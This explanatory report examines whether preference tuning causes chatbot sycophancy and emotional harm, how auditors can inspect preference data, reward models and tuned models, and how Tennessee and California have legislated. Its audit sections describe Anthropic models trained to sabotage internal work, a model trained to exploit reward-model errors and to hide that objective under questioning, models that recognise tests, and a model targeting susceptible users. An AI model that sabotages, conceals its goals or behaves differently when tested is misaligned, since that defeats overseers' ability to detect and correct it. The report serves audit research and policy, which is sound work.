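Other trials found benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell over a university semester in both groups, but faster among students with access to a wellbeing app called Flourish. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness for a time, in one case about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a person helped more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had also met briefly. A rule that made all chatbots colder could therefore deprive some people of this relief, and the four-week evidence gives little reason to expect that it would improve average health.

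### What individual cases can establish

Press reports and lawsuits describe much more serious harms than these trials measured, including delusions and suicides among people who had used chatbots. Cheng and colleagues cite such cases, and US state attorneys general cited them in a letter to AI companies. A surviving chat log can show what the model wrote, in what order, and whether the model encouraged the person or directed them to help. One well-documented case can prove that a product can give a dangerous reply, and researchers can use it to decide what to test.

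A collection of cases cannot show how often chatbots cause such harm. Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot in a given week and that 1 in 100,000 of them would have had a mental health crisis that week without it. About 100 users would have a crisis that the chatbot did not cause. Some of their chat logs would still contain alarming passages, because people in distress often write about it. To show that the chatbot added to the total, an investigator would need the rate of crises among similar people who did not use it.

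Lawsuits produce evidence of uneven quality. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and a settlement usually leaves them untested. In a civil case, a court can find that a product probably contributed to one person's death without establishing how often this happens among other users. But a court can also order a company to hand over logs and internal documents that researchers would otherwise never see.

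With those records and saved versions of the model from before and after preference tuning, an investigator could replay the conversation many times on each version. If the harmful encouragement appeared in 2% of replies before tuning and 30% afterwards, tuning would be the likely reason that the model gave that reply. This would not show whether the person would have died without the reply.

Case reports of rare harms are compatible with null results from trials. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants used the harm-reporting button only to report technical problems. If none of 2,000 people suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit). A harm that affected 1 person in 100,000 would almost certainly be absent from a trial of that size, yet it would affect 100 people among 10 million users. An average can also hide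 harm to a small group, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, where the model learned to target the susceptible 2% of users.

### From a training choice to a harmed person

The table shows what each study varied and what it found. A dash means that the study did not measure that kind of outcome or that the result is not discussed here.

| Study | What researchers varied | Attitudes | Actions | Health, including loneliness |
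|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Behaviour, by prompts or prepared replies | More certain of being right | Fewer written apologies | – |
| Batista and Griffiths | Behaviour, by prompts | More confident in wrong guesses | Fewer found the rule | – |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Behaviour, and exposure in one study | Human company felt less satisfying | – | – |
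| Hackenburg and colleagues | Training, reward-model selection and prompts | Political opinions shifted further | – | – |
| Kirk and colleagues | Behaviour, by a trained steering vector | More attached | No clear difference in goodbyes | No effect of relationship-seeking |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | Less dependent with voice | No clear effect of voice on average socialising | Slightly less lonely with voice |
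| *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* | Exposure | – | More socialising without AI | Less lonely without AI |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Exposure to a wellbeing app | – | – | Less lonely with the app |

Hackenburg and colleagues traced the effect of a reward model through to changed political opinions by randomising the method and measuring the result in the same people. Their evidence does not extend beyond opinions, however, and they rewarded persuasion itself, which ordinary preference tuning does not explicitly target. Kirk and colleagues also measured health, using a vector trained on preference pairs, and found greater attachment but no effect on average health.

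For sycophancy, these studies do not directly link preference tuning to effects on people. Blank and colleagues altered how often a model abandoned correct answers by changing the preference data, while Cheng and colleagues altered people's judgement by changing a model's instructions. Connecting the two results requires assuming that a tuned model's partial agreement affects people in the same way as a prompted model's consistent approval. If tuning raised the share of approving replies by 20 percentage points, the live-chat experiment compared constant approval with none, and the effect was proportional, users' belief in being right would rise by about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. A single-session experiment cannot show whether such a small effect would fade by the next day or accumulate over hundreds of conversations.

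None of these trials randomly assigned people to models tuned on different human feedback and then followed their health or what they did in their own lives. In cases of delusion or death, records may show the outcome and the model's replies, but no experiment described here links them to a training choice.

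## What an audit can examine, and with what access

An auditor working with a developer can see the raters' instructions and comparisons, the reward model and the saved reference model, all of which outside researchers rarely see. The auditor can use these records to connect a training choice to the finished model's behaviour. It makes sense to begin with documents, which take the least effort to check, and then examine the preference data, the reward model and the tuned model.

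### Documents

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the weaknesses of RLHF into problems with the human feedback, the reward model and the tuned model. For each of these, it lists details that a developer should disclose to the public, or at least to an auditor. The table condenses that list and uses "red-teaming" to mean deliberately trying to make a system fail.

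| Part | What to request | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | How the developer chose and trained raters, how it chose examples, the form of feedback, agreement between raters, a description of pretraining | Careless, malicious or unrepresentative raters; examples unlike real use |
| Reward model | The loss function, its treatment of disagreement, test results with red-teaming | Minority views treated as noise; rewards for the wrong features |
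| Tuned model | Test results with red-teaming, including tests for abilities such as deception | Bad behaviour that the reward did not penalise |
| Whole system | Earlier audits, expected failures, plans for monitoring after release | Known risks that the developer has not addressed |

The form of feedback can determine which kind of answer the reward model learns to prefer. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value type A answers at 1. They value type B answers at 10 when they notice the merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. B's average value is therefore 4, but if raters only pick the better of two answers, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model learns to prefer it. An auditor who has only the winners cannot recover how strongly raters preferred them, so the documents must show what raters could express.

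An auditor needs context to interpret agreement rates, because a low rate could reflect careless work or real differences in values. Published rates ranged from 63% to 77%. The auditor should also ask how much data each person supplied, because a malicious rater could plant a hidden trigger by rewarding harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how feasible this would be.

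The list dates from 2023 and assumes human raters and a separate reward model. For a current pipeline, an auditor should add the identity and instructions of any AI judge, the sources of the SFT data, the strength of optimisation, and the checkpoints saved between stages.

Georgetown Law (2025) suggests further questions about sycophancy, such as what share of pre-release safety tests revealed it and whether clinicians help to train a model or only evaluate it afterwards. It also criticises OpenAI for publishing figures on users' mental health with a warning that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones". An auditor can get comparable figures by asking the developer to run each new test on the old model as well.

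### What raters rewarded

Georgetown Law also asks what percentage of a company's training data rewards agreement, flattery or emotional reinforcement. Most companies could not look this up, because a typical comparison records which answer was preferred but not why. Researchers have developed methods to infer the reasons.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) turn each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks complex data into a few recognisable features, to describe these differences. The autoencoder learns 32 features per dataset, of which about four apply to a given pair. A language model writes a short description of each feature from five examples, and the researchers discard descriptions that fail to predict where the feature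 appears in other pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

The table gives some of the results. LMArena is the later name of Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
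| hh-rlhf | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| hh-rlhf | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

A developer who mixed LMArena with hh-rlhf would be training on conflicting signals about refusals. The auditor must also read some of the examples behind each figure. Three quarters of Community Alignment's raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the last row. The examples suggest that raters disliked sustainability advice because it was irrelevant to the question, but a reward model could still learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant.

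Movva and colleagues then tested a repair by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on the relabeled data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no detectable drop on other tests. Random guessing would score 25% on the safety test. This is good evidence that those comparisons caused much of the reward model's fault. The team did not tune a language model with the repaired reward model.

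The method cannot detect a preference about something that doesn't vary among the answers being compared. Community Alignment and PRISM gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model asked for diverse values, and they differed in content. An auditor can check how the answers differ before anyone pays for labels. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers because the numerical representations they used probably don't capture correctness. An auditor who suspects that raters rewarded false statements would need another method.

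*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes raters' preferences in plain language. A language model reads each pair of responses and proposes principles that might explain the rater's choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies the remaining principles to the data, and the researchers keep those that best reproduce the raters' choices. On the pairs where it applied, a preference for numbered lists matched 73% of the choices in AlpacaEval's human ratings, 62% in Chatbot Arena and 72% in PRISM. A preference for overly long answers applied to nearly every pair and matched about 57% of the choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM.

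Findeis and colleagues reversed all the AlpacaEval labels to check that such a list describes the data and not the language model's default preferences. An AI judge given a list derived from half of the reversed data agreed with 61% of the labels in the other half, compared with 34% without a list. On the original labels the list made almost no difference, because the judge's preferences already matched the raters'. Different lists may also fit the same data equally well, and none can prove what a rater was thinking. Movva and colleagues report that their method found over 1.5 times as many significant preferences, including a dislike of refusals in the LMArena data that the list method missed.

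Even if either method finds no problem, the model may still have one. Blank and colleagues found with Olmo 3 that training can make a model more sycophantic even when the preference data do not appear to reward agreement. Auditors can use preference data to decide what to test, but they have to run those tests on the reward model and the language model.

### Whether labels follow the written principles

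If a developer publishes principles for its model, an auditor can check whether the preference labels follow them. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o apply 21 principles, one at a time, to pairs of answers from hh-rlhf and another safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They sorted the pairs into three groups: consensus, where at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other; conflict, where principles favour different answers; and indifference, where no principle favours either. A pair is in conflict, for example, if the answer "take an aspirin" is more helpful but the answer "see a doctor" defers to experts.

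The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, which left raters to decide which principle mattered more. In hh-rlhf, raters usually put rejecting cruelty and conspiracy theories ahead of being helpful or protecting free speech, but no principle always took priority. Even where the principles agreed on the better answer, raters chose the other one 28.9% of the time in hh-rlhf and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

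*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes these departures as raters misreading or ignoring the principles. That is too harsh, because the 21 principles came from a separate project, Collective Constitutional AI, and neither dataset has a complete list of the principles behind it. The 28.9% therefore measures departure from a list the researchers chose later, as judged by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's own choices departed from the consensus less than 1% of the time, presumably because it also defined the consensus. An auditor could get a fairer figure by using the developer's actual instructions and having people check a sample of the AI's judgements.

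Buyl and colleagues also compared how raters, reward models and language models ranked the principles, on a scale where 0% means the same order and 100% means the reverse. On hh-rlhf, the two reward models they trained differed from the raters by 14% and 21%. The language models tuned against those reward models differed from them by 71% and 44%, about as much as before tuning. If that gap is real, an auditor who approved a reward model would still know little about what the language model learned from it. But the researchers asked the language models to pick between two answers and did not examine answers the models wrote. The tuned Llama model went against the consensus 67% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it may have been bad at the task.

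Better records would remove some of the guesswork from an audit. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), a language model records a topic and nine yes-or-no attributes for each prompt and answer, such as whether the user wants actionable steps and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight fixed rules turn the attributes into one of five verdicts, and the answer with the higher-ranked verdict is labeled as preferred. Anyone with the stored attributes can recompute the label without running the language model again. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 labels in their training set this way.

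Reproducing a label does not make it correct. Suppose a student asks why two household chemicals produce a toxic gas, with no request for a method. A mistake about one attribute reverses the label:

| "Asks for actionable steps" | Verdict on a refusal | Verdict on an informative answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (correct) | Unjustified refusal | Helpful compliance | The answer |
| Yes (mistaken) | Justified refusal | Harmful compliance | The refusal |

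This mistake is common. Lyu and Rahmani compared the language model's attributes with the most frequent answer from six people. The model wrongly reported a request for steps in 43 of 182 prompts and never missed a real one. It also failed to produce usable attributes for eight of the 22 prompts marked as harmful and about self-harm, because it replied with a refusal or an offer of support. When the researchers asked the same model to judge the answers directly, it reversed 93 of 443 labels. An auditor can't tell from the records which version was right, but can see exactly which decision to dispute.

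### The reward model

Casper and colleagues point out in their 2023 survey that developers usually evaluate a reward model indirectly, by training a language model against it and asking people to rate the results. This is expensive, and people who approved of a persuasive mistake when labelling the data will probably approve of it again. An auditor can test the reward model directly by comparing its scores for answers that differ in one feature.

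Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the reward model favours agreement with the user. They write a correct and an incorrect answer to a factual question, both of the same length, tone and layout. The reward model scores both answers after a prompt in which the user expresses no opinion, and again after one in which the user says they believe the incorrect answer. The scores here are invented for illustration.

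| User's message | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Incorrect minus correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 2.1 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| States the false belief | 1.4 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

Rewards can only be compared between answers to the same prompt, so the auditor can't conclude anything from the fall from 2.1 to 1.4, but they can compare the figures in the last column. Stating the belief moved the incorrect answer's reward 0.8 points closer to the correct answer's, so this reward model shifts towards the user's belief. The reward gap is still −0.4, which favours correction. At η = 1, a reference model that agrees with the false belief 40% of the time would agree 31% of the time after ideal tuning, compared with 17% if the reward model didn't shift. Tuning with this reward model would therefore reduce sycophancy, but by less than it would without the shift.

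A result from one question is weak evidence. If the auditor repeated the test on 200 questions and found an average effect of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.1. The auditor should also reword each answer without changing anything important and measure how much the reward moves. Because a few very high scores can dominate under strong optimisation, the auditor can also generate many answers with the reference model and read the ones the reward model scores highest.

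Paired answers test only the features the auditor thought of. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to look for others by training sparse autoencoders on a reward model's internal activity and identifying the features that most raise or lower the reward. The paper applies this method to a 7-billion-parameter reward model and uses the features to write, by hand, an answer designed to exploit the model.

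DPO does not train a separate reward model that an auditor could test, but the auditor can calculate an implied reward from how tuning changed the language model's probabilities. Suppose tuning raised the log-probability of an answer that agrees with the user by 3 and that of an answer that corrects the user by 1. At η = 10, the implied reward difference is (3 − 1)/10, or 0.2. The auditor needs the probabilities that the tuned model and the reference model each assign to both answers, which many public interfaces do not provide.

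### The tuned model

People use the tuned model, so an audit also has to test its behaviour. The most informative test is a stage comparison that includes prompts with objections, stored user profiles and long conversations. The auditor should keep the prompts secret. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

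A model might also recognise a test without any help from its developer, as Claude Sonnet 5 often appeared to. An auditor can estimate how much this matters by asking the same question in an obvious test format and in a message adapted from a real conversation. If the model corrects a false belief much more often in the test format, the test score overstates how well it behaves in use.

Some behaviour appears only in certain settings. For a blind test of its own audits, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or making unwanted changes to code. The models generally did this only when Anthropic's staff used them for internal work. An auditor who tested only ordinary chat would probably have found little wrong, even though Anthropic had not trained the models to hide their behaviour.

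Examining a model's internals can provide evidence that behavioural tests cannot. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor checking whether a model panders to conservative or liberal users. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity which kind of user was speaking, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of answers that showed none. In practice, few models would pass this test, because a capable model will usually represent what a user has just said about their politics. Failing would not prove that the model panders, since models can represent information without using it.

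### What each level of access adds

Casper and colleagues distinguish the following kinds of access. The right-hand column applies them to preference tuning.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Use in an audit of preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers | Measure sycophancy, refusals and variety |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as probabilities | Calculate the reward implied by DPO |
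| De facto white-box | Run any analysis through the developer's systems without copying the weights | Train probes, fine-tune the model, search for prompts that make it fail |
| White-box | Work directly with the weights | The same, with fewer technical restrictions |
| Outside-the-box | Read data, code, documents and internal test results | Trace a behaviour to raters, labels or settings |

One argument for giving auditors more than black-box access is that black-box tests can show that a failure exists but can never rule one out, because nobody can try every prompt. Access to the weights makes the search for failures much more efficient, since the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would bring the model closer to failing. Auditors without that access can partly make up for it by developing attacks on open models and trying them on closed ones, which is how researchers produced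 some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than stronger access. The two papers are compatible, because the 2024 paper allows for stronger access and leaves open when an auditor needs it.

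The access an auditor needs to examine preference tuning depends on what they want to find out. They can find out whether a product flatters people by talking to it. To find out whether preference tuning caused the flattery, they also need the reference model, but black-box access to both models is enough. They would learn more about the cause this way than from full access to the weights of the final model alone. To learn which part of the tuning was responsible, they would also need the data and the means to retrain.

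### A blind test of auditors

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors with different access to a model could find a fault planted in it. One team built the faulty model, and four other teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

The first team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes with chocolate or penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained a model on fictional articles and memos about these errors, then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which its training had never rewarded. When a prompt included a news story claiming that reward models score code blocks highly, the model put an unnecessary code block in an answer about solar panels. The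 researchers concluded that it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this tendency when questioned.

| Teams | Access | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model and its training data | Yes, all three |
| One | Prompts and answers only | No |

All three successful teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the supposed errors. Some found it by using sparse autoencoders to look for unusual internal features, and others by getting the model to reveal secret information in conversation. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, but Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search of the data by meaning would have worked too.

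The result supports giving auditors training data, but it doesn't show how much the data mattered compared with access to the model's internals, because the successful teams had both. Only one team had neither, and the teams varied in size and experience. The training data also stated the supposed errors in plain words. With an ordinary reward model, evidence of its faults would be spread across thousands of comparisons that don't describe them, so real audits could be much harder. They could also be easier in one respect, since few developers deliberately train a model to resist questioning about its faults.

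The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary RLHF produces such an objective. Ordinary RLHF can teach a model a habit, such as using too many bullet points because raters liked them. The model in the experiment would adopt a new habit as soon as it read that reward models score it highly, though the researchers first had to teach it about reward models. An auditor can use the researchers' test by describing an invented reward-model preference in a prompt and checking whether the model's answers change.

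In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a public copy of the faulty model and its datasets (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). A regulator could use it to test auditors before relying on them. An auditor who cannot find a known fault with a given level of access should not certify that another model has no faults.

### Developers' objections

Developers worry most that an auditor will leak model weights or training methods, which competitors could copy and others could misuse. In their paper on access, Casper and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that developers can reduce it to about the level they already accept from employees. Employees may even pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then have the developer run them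 on the real model and data. They could also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work at nuclear facilities. Financial auditing offers legal precedents, including confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest.

These safeguards are incomplete because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from certain combinations of outputs. Somebody would therefore have to settle disputes about what an auditor may request. Nobody has yet built an interface that is both flexible enough for a thorough audit and fully secure. Still, a developer can provide much of what an auditor of preference tuning needs, such as instructions to raters, reward scores and answers from two checkpoints, without handing over any weights.

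When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it argued that testing inputs and outputs would always check performance better than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. It is more plausible for checking performance than for identifying causes, which an auditor usually cannot establish from the finished product.

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit access when a company trains on its users' ratings, because the comparisons may contain personal conversations. The mock-data approach would let an auditor analyse the comparisons without reading them, but the sustainability finding required reading examples closely. As a compromise, the auditor could read a sample after the developer has removed identifying details. Auditors rarely need raters' names. Movva and colleagues used anonymous identifiers to estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters,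 unlike the majority, preferred paragraphs to lists. Results about demographic groups need more care because, as Findeis and colleagues warn, people could pick whichever explanation supports a discriminatory claim.

The steps of an audit differ widely in cost. Findeis and colleagues derived some of their lists from only 65 comparisons, and anyone who can query a reward model can score a few hundred pairs of answers cheaply. Retraining a large model to isolate one cause could cost far more, so it makes sense only after cheaper checks have found a problem that matters. Developers can save auditors weeks of work by sharing their fine-tuning code and settings. A detailed audit can in turn help developers find and fix a fault, and a credible one can reassure their customers. But Casper and colleagues expect that, without a legal requirement, developers will have strong incentives to restrict access.

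The remaining objection is that companies will learn to pass audits without improving their models. Buyl and colleagues call a related danger "alignment-washing", in which a formal process gives a false impression of ethical compliance. Secret test questions make audits harder to game, and an auditor with access to the training data can search it for leaked questions. But if the questions change every year, a better score could reflect either a better model or an easier test. The auditor can therefore keep one secret set fixed and add a new set each time.

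The published report must also state what access the auditor had and which methods they used. A finding of "no increase in sycophancy" is weak evidence if the auditor only sent 1,000 prompts to the finished product, and much stronger evidence if they ran those prompts on every checkpoint and then tried to make the model fail.

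## What existing laws and proposals require

Developers can refuse most of an auditor's requests unless a law requires them to comply. US legislators have so far paid more attention to how chatbots behave than to how companies train them. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), compiled for the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals. It describes in detail the bills that had passed at least one chamber, including 16 that had become law. Its "Training Restrictions" column covers limits on the data companies may use for further training. No column covers limits on training methods, so the tracker does not show how many bills restrict preference tuning.

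Only two bills in the tracker are marked for sycophancy. Both are from Washington State, and one is now law. The true number is higher, because California's SB 1119 has a sycophancy clause, which legislators debated at length, but is not marked.

### Tennessee's attempt to outlaw training goals

The clearest proposal for a rule on training methods was the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026). As introduced, the bill would have made it a crime to knowingly train AI to do any of eight things. Some were plainly dangerous, such as encouraging suicide or homicide, or urging people to cut themselves off from their families. Others were things companion chatbots normally do, such as giving emotional support, developing an emotional relationship with someone, or behaving so that a person would feel they could become friends with the chatbot. The list also included posing as a licensed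 health professional and simulating a human being's voice or mannerisms.

The offence would have been a Class A felony, which carries 15 to 60 years in prison and is the same class as second-degree murder. Anyone harmed could also have sued for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. A court could have ordered the developer to retrain the system and to stop running it until the problem was corrected.

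The bill defined training broadly, as using data to teach an AI system to perceive, interpret and learn from data so that it can later make decisions. That covers SFT, RLHF and DPO, so developers could not have avoided the law by switching between them. But a company that only added "be this user's friend" to the system prompt of someone else's general-purpose model would not have trained anything. The bill also excluded customer-service bots, some video-game characters and some voice assistants from its definition of a chatbot. But the offence applied to all "artificial intelligence", which the bill defined much more broadly, so on a plain reading these exclusions would have had no effect.

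The word "knowingly" would have caused more trouble. A company that told its raters to reward companionship would have been easy to prosecute, but one that trained on thumbs-up ratings and ended up with a model that encouraged dependence could have replied that it never intended this. Prosecutors would have needed internal records, such as instructions to raters, and companies would have had a reason to keep fewer of them. The bill also had no exemption for researchers. The team that trained a steering vector to make Llama more relationship-seeking had knowingly done something very close to what the bill prohibited.

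The text of the bill cited no evidence. It banned training a model to encourage suicide and training one to provide emotional support in the same list, with the same penalty, though only the first ban is well supported. A ban on training a model to encourage suicide hardly needs clinical trials to justify it, but a ban on emotional support does, and the trials so far have found little average harm from warmer chatbots over a few weeks and sometimes a temporary benefit.

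None of this became law. Legilist's *SB 1493* (2026) records that a House amendment of 23 April 2026 rewrote the bill as an order for a study with seven components. The House passed that version 88 to 0, the Senate agreed 26 to 4, and the governor signed it on 22 May, according to the legislative tracking site FastDemocracy (2026). The Tennessee Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (TACIR) must carry out the study and report to the governor and the speakers of both chambers by 31 January 2027. Its *Research Plan* (2026) confirms the change, describing the felony as something the bill "would have" created.

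The commission must find out how large the risks are, how they arise from the models and from the way people use them, and which remedies are feasible. It planned to interview AI researchers, companies, clinicians and school counsellors, review published work and other states' laws, and choose draft recommendations in September. The plan includes no experiments, so the commission will depend on existing studies to decide whether training causes the harm, and none of them follows people who used models tuned on different human feedback.

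TACIR also notes that one Tennessee chatbot bill did pass in 2026. It prohibits a chatbot from presenting itself to the public as a qualified mental health professional. The law partly overlaps with SB 1493's fifth item, but it is an outcome rule, so a prosecutor can enforce it by reading what the chatbot wrote.

### The attorneys general and the people who rate answers

A rule on model training could also cover raters, as 42 state attorneys general suggested in a letter of 9 December 2025 to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July, reprints the letter's 16 requests. The first is for companies to write policies on "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and give mandatory training on them to everyone who provides RLHF feedback.

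The letter asks for policies and training but does not specify what raters should prefer, so a company could comply with a short course that changed nothing. A written policy would still give an auditor something to compare with the preference labels. The request also assumes the pipeline of 2022, in which the raters were people a company could train. A training course cannot be given to AI judges, and a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings would have to train millions of its own users if it took the request literally. A policy against sycophancy also would not help raters spot a convincing falsehood.

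The attorneys general also ask companies that detect sycophantic outputs to publish the specific changes they then make to their training data, fine-tuning and evaluations. If OpenAI had done this after the GPT-4o rollback, outsiders could have learned which part of the update it changed, and perhaps how much difference that made. The attorneys general also want companies to test models for sycophancy before release, publish the results, and keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions.

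The letter supports its requests with press reports, parents' accounts and lawsuits. These include reports of chatbots that pursued romantic relationships with children or told a child how to hide having stopped prescribed medication. This evidence does not show that raters' preferences produced the dangerous replies, and a role-playing chatbot may behave this way because of its persona or system prompt. The letter has no legal force by itself, but its signatories can sue under their states' existing consumer protection laws.

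### California's rule on flattering children

California chose an outcome rule. Its first attempt, AB 1064, would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to children unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence or other listed conduct. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, warning that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on children's use. His veto message is reprinted in *SB 1119*, an April 2026 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

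The formula for the ideal tuned model shows why a developer might agree. Tuning multiplies the probability of a harmful reply by a factor that no finite reward can make zero. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 conversations, the harmful reply scores 2 points below a safe one, and η = 2. Tuning then cuts the rate to about 1 in 55,000. Over 10 million conversations, that still leaves about 180 harmful replies, which the developer can foresee.

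SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, instead requires "reasonable measures" to prevent listed behaviour towards users under 18. The legislature named it Adam's Law. The committee's analysis discusses the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts. The right-hand column follows the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which differs in several ways from the draft the committee considered in July.

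| Provision | Draft before the July hearing | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" responses | No excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Independent audit | Every year | Every two years, usually starting by 2029 |
| Full audit report | Sent to the attorney general, who could share it with researchers | Attorney general can obtain it for cause |
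| Children's personal information | Only uses the bill expressly authorised | Only uses needed for the service, safety or legal compliance |
| Punitive damages | Yes | Not mentioned |

The draft defined a response as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". A sycophantic response was excessive if it was likely to have a substantial effect of "subverting or impairing the user's autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", wording that the drafters took from California's privacy law. To prove a violation, a prosecutor would have had to connect a reply to engagement, which would probably have required the company's data, and then to a loss of autonomy, which would have required evidence about users that researchers are only beginning to collect.

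A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the term "sycophantic" pejorative and the definition subjective, and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct instead. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the rule was too vague for companies to follow and might violate the First Amendment. The committee's staff suggested that the bill's author might clarify the definition. The wording had changed by 31 August, when, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), the Assembly passed the bill. The enacted clause covers "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

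The new clause is easier to enforce, because a prosecutor can compare the praise with the thing praised. If a 14-year-old submits a clumsy first poem and the chatbot compares her to Emily Dickinson, nobody needs to know whether she then used the app for longer. But the clause covers much less of what researchers mean by sycophancy. If the chatbot abandons a correct answer to a history question after she insists on a wrong one, it has misled her without praising her. It can also agree, without flattery, that she was right to stop speaking to a friend, and replies of that kind made adults less willing to apologise. Other clauses fill part of the gap by barring a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of the child, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, or discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a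 safety concern.

The statute applies to a companion chatbot regardless of how its developer trained it. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thinks that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can qualify. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the same limits would then apply when a 17-year-old uses an assistant for school work.

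The protections for minors may also affect adults. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or apply these protections to everyone. A company that applied them to everyone would have to take measures against flattering any user.

### The evidence behind SB 1119

The committee's analysis attributes sycophancy to a specific cause, which is unusual for a legislative document. It states that sycophancy "arises during post-training" when developers use human feedback to make models helpful, and it quotes Batista and Griffiths in support, although their study did not test what causes sycophancy. The experiment that reversed Olmo 3's preference labels would have been stronger evidence, but the comparisons between training stages found much of the sycophancy already present after SFT. The committee was therefore right that training on preferences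 can contribute to sycophancy, but too confident that it is the source.

Both California committees relied on Cheng and colleagues' experiments for evidence of effects on people. The Assembly analysis applied their 49% figure to "deceptive, harmful, or illegal behavior", although the comparison also covered ordinary requests for advice. The experiments were not designed to measure effects on children, the only people the statute is meant to protect. The evidence about children consists mostly of lawsuits and surveys. In one survey, about half of teenagers had used companion chatbots, and 11% used them daily. The analysis also reports that a San Francisco psychiatrist had treated 15 patients with psychosis linked to chatbots, but notes that experts stop short of saying the chatbots caused it.

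These weaknesses would matter more if California had adopted a rule on training methods. A legislature can forbid chatbots from telling children to hide self-harm without knowing which training stage causes the behaviour, and a company that disagrees about the cause can choose its own remedy. The flattery clause has the weakest support, because no study the committees cited measured how disproportionate praise affects children.

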